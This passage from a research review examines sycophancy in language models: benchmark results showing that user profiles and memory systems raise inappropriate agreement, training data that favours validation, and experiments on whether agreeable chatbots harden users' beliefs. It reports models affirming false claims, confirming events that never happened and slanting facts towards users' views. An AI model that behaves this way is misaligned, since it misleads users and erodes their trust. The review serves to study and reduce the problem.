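The study's conclusion that models systematically adapt to the user's framing is therefore based mostly on their responses to explicit instructions. Yes/no answers may also miss smaller shifts that a five-point scale would detect. Several of the topics, such as whether gravity makes objects fall, have such clear answers that a model is unlikely to change its response.

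### Agreement without knowledge of the user's views

A model can reinforce a user's bias without first detecting it. If the model tends to agree with whatever people tell it, a user who expresses a bias in their question will get support for that bias.

Jain and colleagues measured sycophancy with ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They rewrote the posts so that any student could plausibly have sent them, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. They compared answers given without context, with the student's conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. Changes are in percentage points.

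| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles increased sycophancy by far the most in three of the models, but they came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have caused much of the increase. GPT 5.1 did not become significantly more sycophantic with either kind of context, so the increase isn't inevitable. Even without any context, 41% of its answers were sycophantic, and personalisation cannot explain those.

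Sycophancy did not rise more where the model understood the student's personality better. Synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the student raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect for reasoning errors such as the planning fallacy. Six of eight models became slightly more biased after an earlier message in which the user showed a bias, but mainly because there was an earlier message, not because of the bias in it. Some of what looks like adaptation to a person may therefore be a general effect of longer prompts.

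### Profiles, memories and claims that need correcting

To find out which parts of the context matter, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages. Each message was designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model talking to a particular synthetic user. They labelled the claim in each message in advance, for example as invalid or contested, and a model judge used the labels to decide whether agreement was appropriate. On 299 test items, the judge matched the majority of three human labels 92% of the time. The table shows how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed with the text placed before the message.

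| Text before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Conversations with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation | −1.45 |
| Another person's profile | Little change |

Because another person's profile had little effect, the models must have responded to the match between the user and the message. This supports the third premise more directly than the Reddit results do. All 14 models showed a rise, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A matching profile might sometimes make agreement more reasonable, for instance by showing that the user has relevant experience, but the labels stayed the same whatever information the model had about the user,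 so the rise could include some justified agreement.

Memory systems can have larger effects. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested three forms of sycophancy. In the fact test, the user makes a false claim about a subject related to their profile. In the memory test, the user refers to something that never happened, which the model should not confirm. In the value test, the user makes an exaggerated value claim and invites the model to take their side. The table gives the range of scores across four memory systems for resisting each form, out of 100.

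| Model | Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Fact | 81 | 38–44 |
| | Memory | 68 | 22–27 |
| | Value | 83 | 43–51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fact | 89 | 56–62 |
| | Memory | 26 | 14–17 |
| | Value | 88 | 56–67 |

The fall on the fact test is the most worrying, because a person's history can't make a false claim true. Gemini already did badly on the memory test with no memory, so the memory systems made an existing weakness worse. The fact and value tests have only 100 questions each, drawn from the histories of 20 users, and a language model scored the answers.

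Hu and colleagues also found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Attention is the weight a model gives each token when it computes the next one. This could explain the sycophancy, but the evidence is only correlational.

### How training can encourage agreement

A common explanation of sycophancy is that human raters like agreement and RLHF teaches models to provide it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked for this preference in three datasets of human preferences by comparing how validating the preferred and rejected answers were. Most often the two were equally validating. The preferred answer was more validating more often than it was less validating, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five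 countries.

Much of the preference for validation was appropriate because the users' claims were valid. But when users made invalid claims on moral or personal matters, raters in Chatbot Arena still favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less validating one, by 2.3 points. The preference therefore seems to depend a good deal on who gives the ratings and in what setting.

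Training a model on values that seem good can have the same side effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", which nobody had asked for. For each value, the researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B twice by reinforcement learning, once with instructions that favoured the value and once with instructions that favoured its opposite.

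After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasised a value, 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite and 37.9% when they were neutral. The gap between emphasising a value and emphasising its opposite was widest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further.

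These 20 values were not typical. The researchers picked them because a judge applying them was likely to favour sycophantic answers. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. The result still matters for anyone who trains a separate adapter for each value, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did. An adapter for caring might make a model less likely to correct the users who value care most, so a developer should check for this before using it.

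### What reduces the effect

The simplest remedy, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, is to leave the profile out when a question calls for facts or correction. Their baseline indicates that removing a matching profile would reduce inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average. Moving the profile further from the question also helps. A long technical conversation between the two reduced the profile's own contribution from 6.97 points to 3.87.

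Filtering memories before the model uses them works only partly. Hu and colleagues tried five methods. Some prompt the model to judge whether each memory is relevant, and others condense the memories. With GPT-4o mini, the stronger methods improved the overall OP-Bench score by up to 20% but lowered performance on a separate test of using memories correctly by up to 8.5%. Gentler methods did not lower performance on that test, but they improved the OP-Bench score by at most 6.7%. The overall score also covers irrelevant and repetitive answers, so the reduction in sycophancy alone could be larger or smaller. No method brought the score of a model with memory close to that of the same model without it.

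Users may also be able to reduce inappropriate agreement by inviting disagreement. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, inappropriate agreement without a user profile averaged 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. The two conditions used different messages, so adding "tell me if I'm wrong" to a question might help less than the gap suggests.

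Asking the model for the other side is a more direct approach. Adas and colleagues tested instructions to support or challenge a user's stated view, and models followed them well over half the time overall, so models can often be made to argue against the user. But they also followed such instructions 75% of the time on whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, sometimes by bringing in curved surfaces. A standing instruction to challenge the user could therefore stop a model from agreeing without good reason, but make it dispute correct statements instead.

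Instructing the model to present other views only on contested questions would avoid this and would suit the second tier of the scheme by Kirk and colleagues, but none of these studies measured how well it works. Jain and colleagues propose several related features, also untested. One would show which memories shaped an answer, and another would automatically compare the answer with the one the model would give without them. Reading both versions would be especially useful on a topic like the wealth tax, where every sentence of a slanted answer can be accurate and the user has no other way to notice what is missing.

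## Whether agreement from a model entrenches a user's beliefs

Chatbots instructed to agree with people leave them more certain, and sometimes more extreme, than chatbots instructed to challenge them. This doesn't show that ordinary chatbots entrench beliefs, and in the broadest experiment with a no-chatbot group, talking to an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings slightly closer together. Most of this research tested agreement with something the person had just said, so it provides little evidence about personalisation from a profile or memories.

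These findings are relevant to the last two premises of the bias-reinforcement argument, which are that the user's belief grows stronger and that answers not adapted to the user would not have strengthened it.

### The experiment that would settle the question

Researchers would randomly assign people to different kinds of help and measure their beliefs beforehand, immediately afterwards and some weeks later. The table shows invented results for people who initially favour a wealth tax, with support rated from 0 to 10.

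| Help with the question | Before | Immediately after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers adapted to the user | 7.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Unadapted answers | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Opposing answers | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| The user's own web search | 7.0 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| None | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

After a month, adapted answers have raised support by 0.6 points compared with no help, so the belief has strengthened. Unadapted answers have raised support too, so adaptation accounts for only 0.3 points of this increase. A study would find a difference of 0.8 points if it compared adapted answers only with opposing ones, and no difference if it compared them only with search.

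Opponents of the tax would need a separate analysis, since shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. To separate the effect of personalisation from that of agreement, another group should get agreeable answers from a model given only their question. Researchers should also measure confidence, the search for further evidence and liking for the model separately from belief, because any of these can change without the others.

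Much research on sycophancy has not measured how people respond to it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed the usual tests, such as giving the model a user's biography or asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophantic answers. Batzner and colleagues suggest calling such results "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" unless people have judged the answers. Their criticism still applies to tests such as OP-Bench, where a language model scores the answers, but several newer experiments do measure how people respond.

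### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user. The user proposes an explanation, the chatbot supplies examples chosen to fit it, and the user treats those examples as a fair sample.

Suppose a hidden rule determines which sequences of three numbers are allowed, using numbers up to 20. The true rule is "any three even numbers", which allows 1,000 sequences. A user thinks it equally likely that the rule is "three consecutive even numbers in rising order", which allows only 8. The user proposes the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. If every sequence a rule allows is equally likely, this one has a probability of 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. By Bayes' rule, the user's belief in the narrow rule rises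 from 50% to:

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/1,000) = 99.2%

The user is now almost certain of the wrong rule. A randomly chosen even sequence would nearly always have ruled it out.

Batista and Griffiths prove that such a chatbot leaves average belief unchanged if people propose each rule as often as they believe in it. In the example, half the users propose the narrow rule and become almost certain of it. The other half propose the broad rule, and nearly all of them see a sequence that rules out the narrow one. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%, although nearly everyone is now certain. The proof assumes that users don't suspect the chatbot of choosing examples to suit them. A user who knew it did so would still be at 50% after seeing 8-10-12.

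To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Everyone first saw the sequence 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences for the second and third rounds. The table shows four of the five groups.

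| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without instructions on how to choose sequences, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as when told to confirm the participant's rule. The effect on confidence was large, with a gap of about one standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ) between the groups given confirming and contradicting sequences. The difference between those two groups in finding the rule could easily be chance, but the difference between the groups given random sequences and the uninstructed chatbot could not.

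The study can't show whether people would have done better alone, because everyone in it used a chatbot. They might not have, since Wason's original participants also mostly proposed sequences that fitted their own rule. More people also dropped out of the group given random sequences, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group given confirming ones. The chatbot responded only to the rule a participant had just proposed, so the study is evidence about agreement, not personalisation.

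### Political attitudes and personal conflicts

Real beliefs may be harder to change than guesses about a number game. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the groups in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot that had no special instructions, one with a chatbot told to validate their views, and one with a chatbot told to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and moved on to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

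The validating chatbots made attitudes more extreme and certain, while the disagreeable ones made them less so. Users of the validating chatbots also rated themselves more favourably on traits such as intelligence and empathy. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments are therefore evidence that a developer could build a chatbot that hardens political views, but not that existing ones do so by default.

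*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on AI advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human readers had judged one person to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either affirmed that person's actions or agreed with the human verdict, and rated the situation from that person's point of view. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic group's ratings differed from the other group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

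| Rating | Conflict they read about | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but one point on a seven-point scale is still a large change for one conversation. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 people, and again found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair conflicts.

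These ratings measure people's intentions, so they don't show whether anyone apologised less. The two experiments in the 2025 version also lacked a control group that received no advice. The sycophantic chatbot may have convinced people that they were right, or the other chatbot may have convinced them that they were wrong. Only the first would be bias reinforcement. Neither chatbot had a profile of the user, so this too is evidence about agreement rather than personalisation.

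### An ordinary chatbot compared with none

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included the missing comparison. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much to invest in shares, how much to give a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. For each decision, participants first said which way they leaned. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one or went straight to the final choice. The chatbots used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

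The main measure was polarisation, the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. Suppose that, without a chatbot, people who lean towards generosity give a stranger $1.20 more than people who lean against it. If a conversation with the chatbot cuts this gap to $0.95, it has reduced polarisation.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
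|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap, in SDs | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, yet it reduced the gap by about a fifth. The more sycophantic one left the gap almost unchanged. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

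Conlon and Schwardmann think that the ordinary chatbot made people's choices more moderate because it also told them things they had overlooked. Someone who leans towards a choice has probably thought less about the reasons against it, so hearing one of those reasons may have more effect than hearing another reason in favour. The ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, which supports this explanation.

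Some of the reduction may come from random changes of mind, which pull the two groups together when a task has only two options. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced choices with ratings of certainty in the three two-option tasks, the overall reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.13 SDs. Random changes of mind can't explain the gain in accuracy, though.

The results for confidence differed from those for choices. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were more certain that they had made the best decision, by 0.14 SDs on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 SDs on tasks without one. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but appeared to improve accuracy less. A rise in confidence alone is a poor sign of entrenchment, because people can have good reason to feel surer after learning something.

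### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement with the work on personal conflicts probably comes from the comparison group. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, their main finding would have been that extra sycophancy widened the gap between the two sides by about 0.18 SDs, which is similar to Cheng's result. Both findings can be true, because a very sycophantic chatbot can be worse than a less sycophantic one even when an ordinary chatbot is better than no chatbot.

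The results from Wason's number game are harder to reconcile, because even the uninstructed chatbot seemed to do badly there. Confidence rose with an ordinary chatbot in both studies, but accuracy differed. In the number game, the chatbot mainly supplied sequences, so if those were biased, people had little else to learn from. In a tax problem, a chatbot can agree with the user's first guess and still explain how to do the calculation.

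Sycophancy may also have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake, as Conlon and Schwardmann accept. One of their thirty tasks was to divide training time between two imaginary horses, which few people feel as strongly about as abortion or a quarrel with a friend. They found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks involved choices such as sharing a few dollars.

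Money could also have made participants more open to counterarguments. Their choices had real financial consequences in 24 of the 30 tasks, whereas people aren't paid to judge a quarrel fairly. Researchers could test this by paying a random half of participants for accuracy on the same factual questions.

Length of exposure probably explains little of the disagreement between the studies, because all the conversations were short. Conlon and Schwardmann's lasted between two and a half and four minutes, and most people finished the number game in less than six minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did. This is mildly reassuring about heavy users, but they may differ from others in other ways, and a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of the effect of months with an assistant that remembers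 them.

### One-sided evidence and flattery

A sycophantic model both praises users and selects facts and arguments that support their views, and the selection seems to affect beliefs more. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment by having some chatbots provide facts and others only validate or disagree. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments best predicted the effect on choices, and flattery predicted it worst. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in a user's conflict less often, which could partly explain why users became less willing to make amends.

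A study of spoken conversations appears to fit this pattern. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain, before and after the experiment, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some spoke to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. In some conversations the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far, in others that it had not gone far enough, and in the rest they gave it no position.

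Users' opinions moved towards whichever position the model maintained, and moved further when that position was pro-feminist. They also moved in the pro-feminist direction when the model had no assigned position, presumably towards its default view. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic. Sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation, but was not associated with a change of opinion.

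This is weak evidence that sycophancy is harmless. Frantzi and colleagues had another language model label each transcript as sycophantic or not, rather than assigning people to more or less sycophantic models. When nearly every transcript gets the same label, few are left for comparison. An average shift also doesn't show whose views changed. Critics of feminism may have become less critical, which would mean that the model drew people towards the view it expressed, or supporters may have become more committed, which would be reinforcement.

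Whether people like agreeable models is a separate question from whether those models entrench their beliefs. Participants in Rathje's experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, by less than 0.1 points on a five-point scale. People may enjoy some agreement but not keep wanting more.

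Rathje's participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This complicates the recommendation by Batzner and colleagues that researchers measure how people perceive sycophancy. Such ratings help show what users notice, but a user who doesn't notice that the facts are one-sided may still come to believe them.

### Whether personalisation adds to the effect

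Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, come closest to testing personalisation itself. They assigned 266 people to read a fixed statement, debate a standard chatbot or debate a personalised one that had access to their personal context. The debates covered 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. The researchers measured both the person's and the chatbot's positions before and after.

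People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbots' positions moved substantially towards those of the person they were debating. Both moved more when the chatbot was personalised. People and chatbots were most likely to change position in exchanges where people told personal stories.

The chatbots' movement supports the earlier premise that answers shift towards the user. The study provides little evidence that people's beliefs then harden, although a study of this size could have missed a small effect. Even the larger shifts with personalisation may not be reinforcement, because the chatbot argued for a position of its own, and a participant who disagreed with it and then moved towards it would have become less extreme. Testing the fourth premise would require data on how many people moved further in the direction they already favoured.

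In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that personalisation should be treated as a separate dimension of sycophantic messages. "You're right" and "You're right, as your years of nursing have taught you" express the same agreement, but the second also uses the person's history. An experiment could keep the facts and the amount of agreement constant and vary only the personal reference. A second comparison could have the model select facts based on the user's profile. The evidence on one-sided facts suggests that personalising the selection of facts is the greater risk to users' beliefs.

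### What people would otherwise read

Defenders of chatbots can object that people already choose agreeable sources. Someone worried about coffee may search for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Leung and Urminsky which found that people often search this narrowly. The results match the wording and reinforce what the person already believed, and people don't recognise that their search was biased. If the alternative to an agreeable chatbot is a search like this, the chatbot may do no more harm.

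A chatbot could even be an improvement on search. About 38% of the arguments from Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot went against the user's leaning, which may be more opposition than someone would find by searching for the risks of caffeine. But their control group received no information, so the experiment can't show how a chatbot compares with search.

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice could often ask another person instead. In their *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, across 11 models. In an earlier version of the paper, the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and from advice columnists, who risk little by being blunt with strangers. A close friend might take the user's side as readily as a chatbot does. Still, Du and colleagues point out that flattery between people often has witnesses,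 who may ridicule it, while a conversation with a chatbot usually has none.

The effect of an agreeable chatbot therefore depends partly on what it replaces. To measure this, researchers could let one group look into a question as they normally would, give other groups an ordinary or a personalised assistant, and record what everyone reads and whom they ask. This would also show whether people stop looking for other evidence sooner after an agreeable answer. Greater certainty and trust make that plausible, but someone can feel certain and still check another source.
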